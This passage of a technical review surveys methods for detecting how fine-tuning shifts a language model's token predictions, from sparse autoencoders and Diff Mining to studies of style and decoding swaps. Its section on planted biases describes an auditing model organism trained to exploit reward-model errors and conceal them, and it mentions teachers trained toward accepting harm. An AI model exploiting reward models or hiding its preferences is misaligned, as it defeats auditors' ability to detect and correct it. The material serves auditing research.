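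Next, they train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct each list from a small number of features. It has 3,000 features, and about 50 are active for an average word. For each feature, they collect the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50. They keep the feature if the median difference in probability between the two models is above 0.1, or if the median log-ratio is above 1 in either direction. Another language model writes a label for each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

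One of the resulting groups was "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were". The chat-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave this word a higher probability than the base model did in 76% of the examples. The table shows some of these groups. Tjuatja and Neubig did not tag the words; the tags added here follow Universal Dependencies.

| Group | Tag | Median change in probability | Median log-ratio |
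|---|---|---|---|
| "by" before the name of a library or archive | ADP | −0.95 | −6.54 |
| "with" in commands to dismiss or remove something | ADP | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Double commas in parish records | PUNCT | −0.72 | −2.30 |
| Commas before a name in dialogue | PUNCT | +0.15 | +0.27 |
| Conditional "were" | AUX | +0.14 | +0.43 |
| "must" | AUX | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| "who" as a relative pronoun | PRON | +0.11 | +0.19 |

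Prepositions and punctuation marks each include a group that gained and a group that lost, so the average for either class would depend on how many parish records and library notices the text contained.

The chat model was better on 17 of the 26 features, even though its perplexity on the whole text was much worse. Both results can hold because the count ignores the size of the differences. All nine features that favoured the base model had median log-ratios of −2.3 or lower, whereas 14 of the 17 that favoured the chat model had median log-ratios below +1. The features also describe at most 50 words each, or 1,300 of about 80 million words in total, so they are examples of consistent differences and can't replace an average over the text.

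For OLMo 2, the preference-tuned model was better on only two of nine features, the set phrases "so much the" before a comparative and "have a word with". The base model was better at "said" after a line of dialogue, among other things. Tjuatja and Neubig observe that post-trained models in both families seem better at conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions, which fits their use in chat. General sharpening could also explain part of this, because set phrases contain many words that were already likely.

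The features vary somewhat with the autoencoder's random starting values, and Tjuatja and Neubig suggest combining several runs. They also checked whether the features predict what models write. They tested eight strings that either Llama 2 or OLMo 2 predicted better than the other model did, and six appeared significantly more often in text generated by the model that predicted them better. This test compared the two 13-billion-parameter base models, so it doesn't establish the same link for models before and after fine-tuning.

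### Gains across the whole vocabulary

BehaviorBox compares only the probabilities of words that appear in the text. Diff Mining, introduced by Kocher and colleagues, examines the logit of every token in the vocabulary. It can therefore detect that "cake" has become more likely in a news article that never mentions cake. The method has four steps:

1. Take $N$ documents from a general collection of web pages and keep the first $T$ tokens of each.
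2. At each position, compute the raw logit shift of every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the $K$ tokens with the largest increases at that position.
4. Rank all tokens by the number of lists on which they appear.

If $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of document $n$, the count for token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[v\in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if $v$ is on the list and 0 otherwise.

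Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 documents, 30 positions in each and a $K$ of 100, which produces 30,000 lists of 100 tokens. If the lists were random, a given token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 0.07% of them. In practice, the top tokens often appear in more than 10%.

These settings come from tests on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as that the butter should be frozen. Results were good with a $K$ of at least 100, about ten or more positions per document, and at least a few hundred documents. Other models may need different settings. The largest shifts depend strongly on position. The first 30 tokens of a web page may be mostly titles and opening sentences, so a study of word classes should probably sample later positions too.

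Taking the mean or median of each token's shift over all positions gave noisy results or none. Counting the positions where a token's logit rose worked better. In the cake model, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94, while that of "Applied" rose at 20,179, by an average of 0.67. But this count, unlike the top-$K$ lists, depends on the arbitrary constant in the logits.

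#### Separating topics

A single ranking mixes everything that the model learned. To separate several topics, Kocher and colleagues put the shifts into a matrix $M$ with one row for each position and one column for each token. They keep the $K$ largest positive shifts in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the matrix with a small number $B$ of topics:

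$$M_{a,v} \approx \sum_{b=1}^{B} W_{a,b}\,H_{b,v}$$

Here $W_{a,b}$ measures how strongly topic $b$ appears at position $a$, and $H_{b,v}$ measures how much token $v$ belongs to that topic. None of these values can be negative. If "cake" and "bakery" tend to rise at the same positions, and "script" and "code" at others, the factorisation tends to put the two pairs into different topics.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on two sets of false documents, one about baking and the other about comments in computer code. With five topics, one contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words plus a stray "Cake". The other three mostly reflected the form of the tokens. One was almost entirely capitalised word fragments, which matched the headings in the training documents. Another was almost entirely lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese,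 and the last contained assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation. A rise in capitalised nouns could therefore come from the layout of the training documents rather than their subject.

#### Comparison with activation differences

An older method searches for traces of training in the activations, the numbers passed between a network's layers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer. They translated this average into tokens in two ways. The logit lens passes it through the model's final step, as if it were the network's last activation. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt designed to make the model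 output a token for the concept that the average represents.

The 33 models tested had narrow training, such as training on false facts or bad financial advice. An AI agent that had the results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

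Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always making words about cakes more likely. To test this, they replaced the relevant component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

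Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 samples of pretraining text. With 4,000 samples, the traces were substantially weaker, and with 40,000, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In one model, the false facts also became weaker, so the traces there may have declined partly because the model learned less.

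Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with this method on versions of the Qwen3-1.7B cake model. The training data ranged from only cake documents to a mixture with twice as much pretraining text as cake text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its results described the training more accurately. They attribute this to the small logit gains of unlikely tokens, which remain useful when the average activation difference is too weak to interpret.

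The comparison covers one small model and one subject. It also used the logit lens, which had given weaker results than Patchscope in the earlier study, so the gap might be smaller against the strongest version of the activation method. As a side effect, dilution in many cases added pornographic words to Diff Mining's lists, perhaps because earlier tuning had suppressed these words and the ordinary web text restored them.

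#### Recovering planted biases

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a model with many hidden preferences. Researchers at Anthropic built the original version to study audits of language models. They taught it about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an open version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The version that Kocher and colleagues tested, based on Llama 3.3 70B, had 52 such biases and had been trained further to conceal them.

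On ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The table gives examples, with the share of positions at which each token was on the list.

| Token | Share of positions | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | General subject of all 52 biases |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin, a programming language |
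| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of each element mentioned |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| population | 7.7% | They prefer answers that give the population of a country mentioned |

An auditor can use these tokens to decide where to look, but can rarely tell from them what the model does. For example, an auditor can't tell from "Kotlin" whether the model favours or avoids a feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues matched "math" to a preference for reassuring people that mathematics can be difficult, which nobody could infer from the token alone. Words as broad as "math" and "Tech" could fit many biases, so a useful control would be to match the same list to biases that the model doesn't have.

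### Why topic nouns appear on these lists

Most of the words in the table are nouns or names, whereas comparisons on a chat model's own answers often find discourse markers such as "However". This is partly because Diff Mining counts large logit gains even for tokens that remain very unlikely. In the invented example below, no other logits change at either position.

| | "cake" in a news article | "However" at the start of a sentence |
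|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned probability | 0.000019 | 0.30 |
| Raw logit shift | +2.94 | +2.10 |
| KL divergence of the prediction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.00004 | 0.32 |

"Cake" has the larger logit shift, but the KL divergence is more than 8,000 times as large for "However". The fine-tuned model would write "cake" at this point about once in 53,000 attempts, so a study of the model's own answers would almost never record the gain. Diff Mining counts the gain in full if it is among the 100 largest at that position.

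Topic words also have more chances to be counted. In the cake model, "cake" gained at nearly every position. If "However" gained only where a sentence could begin, and only one position in 20 could begin a sentence, it could appear on at most 5% of the lists.

Kocher and colleagues' method of judging relevance further favours nouns. They remove common stopwords, which are mostly function words, then ask a language model how many of the remaining tokens relate to the training. They tell the model to reject generic tokens, be especially strict with verbs, and ignore words typical of chat. The share of relevant tokens is therefore unsuitable for comparing parts of speech.

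Nine of the 52 tokens on the unfiltered list for the planted-bias model are function words, namely prepositions or conjunctions such as "for", "in", "to" and "and". All nine are in 33rd place or lower, and each is on 7% to 8% of the lists. English has only a few hundred function words, so even with variants in spelling and spacing they probably make up less than 1% of a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, yet they account for 17% of the list. A list dominated by nouns doesn't show that nouns gained more than other classes, because most words in the vocabulary belong to open classes such as nouns.

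The top tokens also depend on what the training examples have in common. A version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright" among its top tokens. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word "smile". Its top tokens included "selfies" and "photographs", but also many that join a dash to a function word, such as "—you" and "—it". Diff Mining can therefore detect a stylistic habit if it changes logits in many contexts.

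The words on the list needn't occur in the training data. One model learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers written by another model with that preference. Its top tokens on web text included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

### Behaviour that depends on context

One of the planted beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. The list of 52 tokens from mostly English web text contained no clear sign of this. Kocher and colleagues then used a multilingual collection of reasoning texts, where "color" ranked first and appeared on 16.8% of the lists. "Verde", "violet", "green" and "blue" ranked lower.

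It was absent from the first list because a behaviour can be very strong in its own context and still be too rare overall to be included. If 1% of the reference positions were in Spanish and "color" were listed at every one of them, it would appear on only 1% of the lists, whereas the last of the 52 tokens from web text appeared on 7.0%.

Even the multilingual result doesn't show that the behaviour is specific to Spanish, because the list also contained colour words in French and Vietnamese. Computing a separate list for each language would test this. Changing the reference text can hide or reveal other biases. "Kotlin", in fifth place on web text, was missing from the top 100 on the multilingual collection. On a set of school mathematics problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, which matched a planted preference for expressing probabilities as odds. Using several kinds of reference text and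 keeping their results separate is safer than relying on one.

Even a varied collection covers only contexts that someone thought to include. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* proposes letting an AI agent write its own prompts, because a fixed set can miss important differences, especially rare ones. An agent that noticed an odd colour word in one Spanish answer could ask for more answers in Spanish and in other languages. But prompts chosen this way aren't a representative sample, so they are better for discovering a difference than for estimating the average shift of a word class.

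## Which word classes shift most

No published study appears to report logit shifts for every part of speech in an ordinary fine-tune. Researchers have instead used coarser classes, compared models other than a base model and its fine-tuned version, or counted words in generated text. Function words shift most in some of these comparisons and content words in others, and the ranking can depend on which model wrote the text and how the researchers counted.

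### Two teachers trained in opposite directions

Tang and Yen, whose experiments with teacher and student models supplied several earlier examples, give the most detailed breakdown. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B using the same 22 first-person scenarios. Each scenario ends at a decision and has two continuations, one that accepts a risk of harm to people and one that avoids it. They trained one teacher towards the harm-accepting continuations and the other towards the harm-avoiding ones, and perturbed each model towards the opposite choice during training.

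On a benchmark where models must choose between an operational goal and human safety, the original model avoided harm in 51% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 25% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. All three scored between 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, so the training changed the models' choices without measurably affecting their knowledge.

Both teachers then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. At each position in an answer, they gave both teachers the same prefix. They counted the written token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer ranked it first and the other teacher did not. About 2% of the tokens in each teacher's answers were divergence tokens.

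| Answers written by | Class | Divergence rate | Enrichment | Share of divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting teacher | Symbols | 0.94% | 0.47 | 20.0% |
| Harm-accepting teacher | Function words | 2.54% | 1.26 | 26.8% |
| Harm-accepting teacher | Content words | 3.00% | 1.49 | 53.2% |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | Symbols | 1.10% | 0.56 | 23.8% |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | Function words | 4.46% | 2.26 | 50.4% |
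| Harm-avoiding teacher | Content words | 1.45% | 0.74 | 25.9% |

Dividing a class's share of divergence tokens by its enrichment gives its share of all tokens. By this calculation, symbols make up about 43% of the tokens in both sets of answers, content words about 35% and function words about 22%. Since the mix is nearly the same for both teachers, it can't explain the contrast between the teachers.

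Content words and function words can both have an enrichment above 1, because symbols are common and rarely diverge, so it is more informative to compare the two directly. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, content words diverged only slightly more often than function words (3.0% against 2.5%). In the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, function words diverged three times as often as content words.

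#### Individual words

The articles "the" and "a" make up nearly half of the function-word divergences in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. "The" was a divergence token 11,987 times, or 7.9% of its occurrences, and "a" 5,857 times, or 12.1%. Without these two words, the rate for function words would fall from 4.5% to about 3.1%, still twice the rate for content words.

The harm-accepting teacher's answers contain "the" almost as often, but it was a divergence token in only 0.4% of its occurrences, against 35% for "how". In the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, "how" was never a divergence token. Content words differed just as sharply. "Spread" was a divergence token in 38% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and "hold" in 39% of its occurrences in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, but neither was ever a divergence token in the other teacher's answers.

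Content words make up more than half of the harm-accepting teacher's divergence tokens, but they are spread over so many different words that few of them are among the most frequent. For both teachers, the most frequent divergence tokens are mainly function words, punctuation and formatting marks, so a list of them would give the wrong impression of the classes.

#### One difference counted in two classes

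A single difference in style could produce both teachers' patterns. Suppose the harm-avoiding teacher writes "Calculate the force" where the harm-accepting teacher writes "Calculate force". In the first answer, the divergence token is "the", a function word. In the second, it is "force", a content word, because the harm-avoiding teacher would have written "the" at that point. Tang and Yen classify the token in the text, not the one the other teacher would have written, so the class assigned to the same disagreement depends on which teacher's answer they score.

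The word counts fit this explanation. "The" makes up 3.9% of the harm-avoiding teacher's tokens and 3.3% of the harm-accepting teacher's. The same explanation accounts for why "the" almost never diverges in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, because the harm-avoiding teacher would usually use an article in the same places.

Tang and Yen also tried a stricter definition, which counts a divergence token only if it also differs from the original Qwen3-32B's first choice. This is closer to a before-and-after comparison because it excludes positions where only the other teacher's first choice differed from the original model's.

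| Answers written by | Function words, stricter enrichment | Content words, stricter enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting teacher | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 2.16 | 0.80 |

The harm-avoiding teacher's preference for function words remains, but the harm-accepting teacher's lead for content words disappears. Some of that lead must therefore have come from positions where only the harm-avoiding teacher had changed from the original model. The harm-avoiding teacher would produce such positions if it had learned to insert articles before nouns.

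Even the stricter definition misses any change that both teachers share, because it requires them to disagree. It also records only changes in the first choice, so a swap between two almost equally likely words counts as much as the reversal of a confident prediction. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the students' training weakened the transfer of the teachers' tendencies, so these tokens do affect behaviour. However, that test didn't separate the effects of function words and content words.

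### Differences between random seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) break down KL divergence by part of speech in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, but they compare models that differ only in their random seed. They used small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they took five pretraining runs and measured the average KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of varied English text. They then grouped the positions by the next word's part of speech.

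By the end of training, the runs agreed more on determiners, personal pronouns, prepositions and modal auxiliaries than on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and more on frequent tokens than on rare ones. Because function words are usually frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues ran a regression that included part of speech, frequency and predictability together. It supported their main results.

The gap between the classes opened early in training. At first, all the runs learned to predict words by their overall frequency, and their predictions became more alike. When they began to use context, their predictions moved apart, particularly on content words, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. Two models trained on the same data can therefore diverge on nouns and verbs as they improve, even if their developers wanted them to learn the same things.

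This makes it less surprising for content words to shift most than for function words to. The harm-accepting teacher's slight lean towards content words is consistent with what seeds alone would suggest, but the harm-avoiding teacher's pattern goes against it. The comparison is rough because separately pretrained models can differ far more than two models fine-tuned from the same weights. KL divergence can also rank word classes differently from changes in the first choice. Two models fine-tuned with different seeds, as described earlier, would be a better baseline.

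### Prompting for one part of speech

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) tested how closely a prompt could make a model spread its probability evenly over words of one class, with separate tests for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives. They didn't measure how predictions on a text changed.

For each test, they chose 100 tokens of the same class at random and set a target probability of 1% for each. They then searched for a prompt that brought the model's next-token distribution as close as possible to the target, measured by KL divergence. Their method can directly adjust the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, so the prompt need not correspond to real words. They repeated this for 100 random sets of tokens per class, tried five starting points for each set and kept the best result.

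The tests covered Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All three instruction-tuned models matched the targets less closely than their base models did. All six models did best on adjectives.

Tuning can't have caused the advantage for adjectives, because the base models have it too. To detect an effect on a particular class, one would have to compare how much the error rose in each class. For example, if tuning raised the error from 1.0 to 1.3 for adjectives and from 1.5 to 1.8 for nouns, adjectives would still have the lower error, but tuning would have affected both classes equally.

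General sharpening could explain why the tuned models did worse. An even spread over 100 words is very different from the confident predictions that tuned models tend to make, whatever the part of speech. The tests also left out tokens that can have more than one tag, such as "run", which excludes many common English words.

### Supported and unsupported claims

Tokens can also be grouped by whether they belong to a true or a false claim, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did in *Features as Rewards*. The team used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, to correct or retract false claims in its own long answers. Most of the reward came from small classifiers applied to the original model's activations.

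The training also affected answers to which the researchers added no corrections. The fine-tuned model made about 15.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 17.5, while the total number of claims stayed at about 63. To see where its predictions had changed, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the factual claims in each answer and check them with web searches. They then averaged the KL divergence over the tokens of supported and unsupported claims.

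| Text and direction of KL | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 1.31 |
| Fine-tuned model's answers, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 1.24 |

The paper's main text gives the difference as 10% to 20%, but the averages in its appendix work out to 31% and 24%. The direction is the same on both models' answers, so it does not depend on which model wrote the text. Prasad and colleagues see the result as evidence that training mainly changed the predictions it was meant to change, though they note large variation between random seeds.

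Predictability may also explain the difference. A model that invents a date has probably spread its probability over several dates, and uncertain predictions tend to move more during training. Comparing supported and unsupported claims with the same base entropy would show whether factual support matters apart from uncertainty. The result for claims can't be treated as a result for nouns, because a claim may contain names, numbers, verbs and function words.

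### Grammar in generated text

If fine-tuning raises a word's probability in many contexts, the fine-tuned model should write the word more often. Counting words and constructions in generated text is therefore a useful check on logit shifts. But each model continues its own text, so the counts reflect changes in context as well as changes in prediction. A model that learns to write more lists will use more colons, even if it's no more likely than before to use a colon in any given context.

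*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which Reinhart and colleagues gave language models 500 words of human writing and had them continue for another 500. The researchers counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "smiling at the crowd, she sat down", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The base versions of Llama imitated human writing better than the tuned versions.

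In a part-of-speech table, extra participial clauses would show up as extra verbs, and extra nominalisations as extra nouns, but the total for either class might not grow much. If nominalisations made up a tenth of a writer's nouns, doubling them would raise the total number of nouns by only 10%.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also used Biber's approach. They scaled each difference between model and human text by the typical difference between two consecutive human passages, because people's writing also varies from one passage to the next. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models generally did better than instruction-tuned ones on this benchmark. The shifts also depended on genre, and the models did better in English than in Czech.

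*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) analysed sentences with a detailed formal grammar of English. Newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of constructions and words than older base models, and the range of words narrowed more. This fits the other findings, but an early Llama base model and GPT-4o, for example, differ in many ways besides tuning.

### Overused words

Studies of scientific writing have found that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "furthermore". Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, tested how much of this overuse arises after pretraining. They gave six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models the first halves of 42,000 biomedical abstracts and compared the continuations with the real second halves. The abstracts dated from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

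They took one 50-word passage from each continuation and recorded which words it contained and each word's Universal Dependencies tag. They counted inflected forms, such as "finding" and "findings", as one word. A word's overuse is the percentage of model passages that contain it minus the percentage of human passages that do.

Comparing the base and tuned models' averages shows what changed after pretraining. The table gives overuse in percentage points. Some entries are limits rather than exact values, because the published lists include only the highest-scoring words.

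| Word | Tag | Base models | Tuned models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| these | DET | 2.2 | 16.2 | Up 14.0 |
| the | DET | 7.9 | 7.8 | Down 0.1 |
| finding | NOUN | 2.1 or less | 8.0 | Up at least 5.9 |
| result | NOUN | 13.2 | 4.4 or less | Down at least 8.8 |
| suggest | VERB | 9.6 | 9.3 | Down 0.3 |
| that | SCONJ | 12.7 | 6.5 | Down 6.2 |

The determiners include a word that rose sharply and one that hardly moved, and the nouns include one that rose and one that fell. "Suggest" is among the words that tuned models overuse most, but the base models already overused it just as much.

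These figures would fit a change of stock phrase, from "The results suggest that" to "These findings suggest". This is only a guess, because Juzek and colleagues counted words, not phrases. If it's right, that one change made "these" and "findings" more common and "results" and "that" less common, with no general change in determiners, nouns or conjunctions.

#### Scoring the effect of tuning

Juzek and colleagues also scored each word by how much overuse tuning added. They took the smaller of two differences, tuned minus human and tuned minus base, and subtracted any overuse already in the base model. In their example, a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of base-model passages and 20% of tuned-model passages. The differences are 10 and 8 points, and the base model already overuses the word by 2 points, so the score is 8 − 2 = 6.

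The four highest scores were for function words: "to" before a verb (13.0), "these" (11.2), "this" (8.5) and "to" as a preposition (7.6). The top 20 contained nine function words, ten content words and the comma. The content words included "furthermore", "research", "highlight" and "crucial".

Subtracting percentages favours common words. Suppose tuning raises the share of passages containing one word from 30% to 44%, and the share containing another from 0.1% to 1%. The first gains 14 points and the second 0.9, although the second has become ten times as common. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio might better detect rare words like the second. Their method can also understate changes in the most common words, because it counts a passage containing "the" once, however many times the word appears.

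Whether tuning brings a model closer to human writing can depend on which words are counted. Over all words, the tuned model was closer than its base model in five of the six pairs. When only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) were counted, the base model was closer in four pairs, and the tuned model's advantage shrank in the other two. The content-word result agrees better with the studies based on Biber's features, which also found base models closer to human writing.

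Juzek and colleagues call their score a measure of preference tuning, but the tuned models had been through SFT as well. The tuned models also received a chat prompt, while the base models received only the start of the abstract, so some of the difference may come from the prompt.

#### A study that found no significant difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference in style for any pair. It therefore concluded, in contrast to other work, that tuning doesn't cause the typical AI writing style.

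The measurements cover 24 surface features, including semicolons, bullet points, Markdown headers and phrases such as "delve into". None corresponds to a part of speech. Each model wrote 1,000 responses to 15 essay prompts. Mahapatra divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large general text collection and averaged the 24 ratios.

| Pair | Base average ratio | Tuned average ratio | Change | p-value |
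|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average rises thirteenfold but does not reach significance, which suggests a problem with the test. Headers cause most of the rise for OLMo. The tuned model used them about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text did, and this ratio makes up more than four-fifths of OLMo's total over the 24 features. The ratio is so high partly because headers almost never occur in Dolma, the collection used for OLMo. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the collection used for the other models.

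One extreme value can prevent a test from detecting any difference. Suppose tuning raises the ratio of one feature and leaves the other 23 unchanged. A paired t-test across the 24 features then gives a t-statistic of exactly 1 and a p-value of 0.33, however large the increase, because the outlier raises the mean difference and its standard error by the same amount. The reported p-values would fit such a test.

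However, the number of features whose frequency differed from the comparison text by more than 10% rose in all four pairs of base and tuned models, from 18 to 22 for OLMo, from 20 to 22 for both Llama models and from 17 to 18 for Mistral. Four pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the data don't show that base and tuned models write alike.

Mahapatra's results support the narrower claim that some overuse exists before tuning. The model with the highest ratio for "delve into" was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Juzek and colleagues' figures for "suggest" also show overuse before tuning, and their comparison is better because they used human continuations of the same abstracts. A general text collection includes code, fiction and web pages, so even essays written by people would contain more headers and concluding phrases than the collection.

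### Why the rankings differ

More than one study found that the symbols in mathematical solutions rarely shift. Symbols had the lowest divergence rate in both of Tang and Yen's sets of answers, and the Qwen team found mostly numerals, operators and other structural parts of formulas at its low-divergence positions. Once a solution has set up an equation, the next symbol is often almost certain. Layout is an exception. Paragraph breaks attached to punctuation were among the harm-accepting teacher's most frequent divergence tokens, and tuned models often add headers and lists.

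Some of the other differences come from the subject and style of the training data. Medical fine-tuning raised the logits of words such as "diagnosis", so it affected mainly nouns. Chat tuning raised the logits of greetings and discourse markers, which belong to several word classes.

The ranking of word classes can change with the genre of the text even when the models stay the same, as the example of "Calculate the force" shows. Biomedical abstracts also have many places where "these findings" could appear, while solutions to physics problems have few.

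The choice of measure affects the ranking most when classes differ in frequency or predictability. Counts and differences in percentage points favour common function words, while ratios favour rare words, most of which are content words. KL divergence usually gives more weight to uncertain predictions, and the seed comparison suggests that content words will often shift most by this measure whatever the training.

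A study could remove several of these ambiguities by scoring the same texts with all the models and tagging the base and fine-tuned models' first choices at each position, as well as the word in the text. The table below uses invented data to show 100 positions where a base model and a fine-tuned model disagree.

| Base model's choice | Fine-tuned: determiner | Fine-tuned: noun | Fine-tuned: other |
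|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Noun | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Other | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The fine-tuned model chose a determiner at 40 of these positions and the base model at 15. Most of the increase comes from the 30 positions where the base model chose a noun instead, which suggests a change in the use of articles. The models chose different nouns at 20 other positions, a change in vocabulary that doesn't affect the number of nouns.

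## Decoding experiments that swap or transfer the shifted tokens

A table of disagreements shows which words two models choose differently, but not whether those choices affect the quality of the answer. Suppose RLVR makes a model better at mathematics and also makes it write "Thus" where it used to write "So". Both changes will appear in any comparison of the model before and after RLVR, even if "Thus" does nothing for accuracy. The size of a shift doesn't show whether it affects the answer either, because a large shift may only replace a word with a synonym, while a small one may lead to a different method of solution.

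Researchers can test whether a token matters by changing it while the model is generating text. If they replace "Thus" with the original "So" and the model still solves as many problems, the change to "Thus" wasn't needed.

### Cross-sampling

The Qwen Pilot Team ran such a test in *Sparse but Critical*, using a procedure it calls cross-sampling. One model writes the answer, and the other supplies a token wherever their predictions differ strongly.

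1. Both models receive the prompt and the answer so far, and the program computes the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, the program samples the next token from the supplying model. Otherwise, it samples from the writing model.
3. The program appends the token and returns to step 1.
4. Once the supplying model has provided a set number of tokens, called the budget, the writing model finishes the answer alone.

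In the forward direction, the base model generates the text and the RLVR model supplies tokens. In the reverse direction, the roles are switched. The team tested both directions on AIME problems with SimpleRL and DAPO, the two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B described earlier, using thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1.

| AIME year | RLVR model | Tokens supplied by | Changed tokens per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy |
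|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → above 25% |
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| 2024 | DAPO | RLVR model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → above 14% |
| 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → below 4% |
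| 2025 | DAPO | RLVR model | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → above 33% |
| 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 | 9.9% | 32% → below 4.5% |

Each count is the number of changed tokens needed to reach roughly the accuracy of the supplying model. The counts exclude tokens that both models picked. In the first row, for example, the RLVR model supplied about 75 tokens per answer, but only 38 of them changed the text.

DAPO needed many more swaps than SimpleRL, partly because it had improved accuracy more and partly because the answers were longer. Dividing the number of swaps by the share of tokens swapped gives about 1,000 tokens per answer in the first row and 3,600 in the third.

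Some recovery is inevitable, because with a threshold of zero and no limit on the number of changes, the supplying model would choose every token on which the two distributions differ, and the result would be equivalent to its own answers. The experiments are informative because they show how few changes were enough. The counts may be slightly too low, because the team took them at the point where accuracy reached its target, and random variation can make that happen early.

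Accuracy changed gradually as the budget grew, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. If all 38 swaps in the first row contributed equally, each would raise the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5%. But the curve averages over many answers, so it would look much the same if a single swap decided each answer and the position of that swap varied between answers.

As a control, the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose slowly. This control is weak because the two models nearly agree at more than 83% of positions, so most random insertions change nothing. A stricter test would match the number of tokens that changed. For the reverse direction, a useful control would replace the same tokens with the RLVR model's own second choices. If accuracy fell just as far, the disruption itself would be the cause, rather than the return of the base model's preferences.

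#### Choosing positions by log-ratio

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, compared several rules for choosing which tokens to replace. The base model samples a token. Depending on the rule, the program then replaces it with one from the RLVR model if the base model's entropy is high, the KL divergence is high, or the sampled token has a strongly negative log-ratio.

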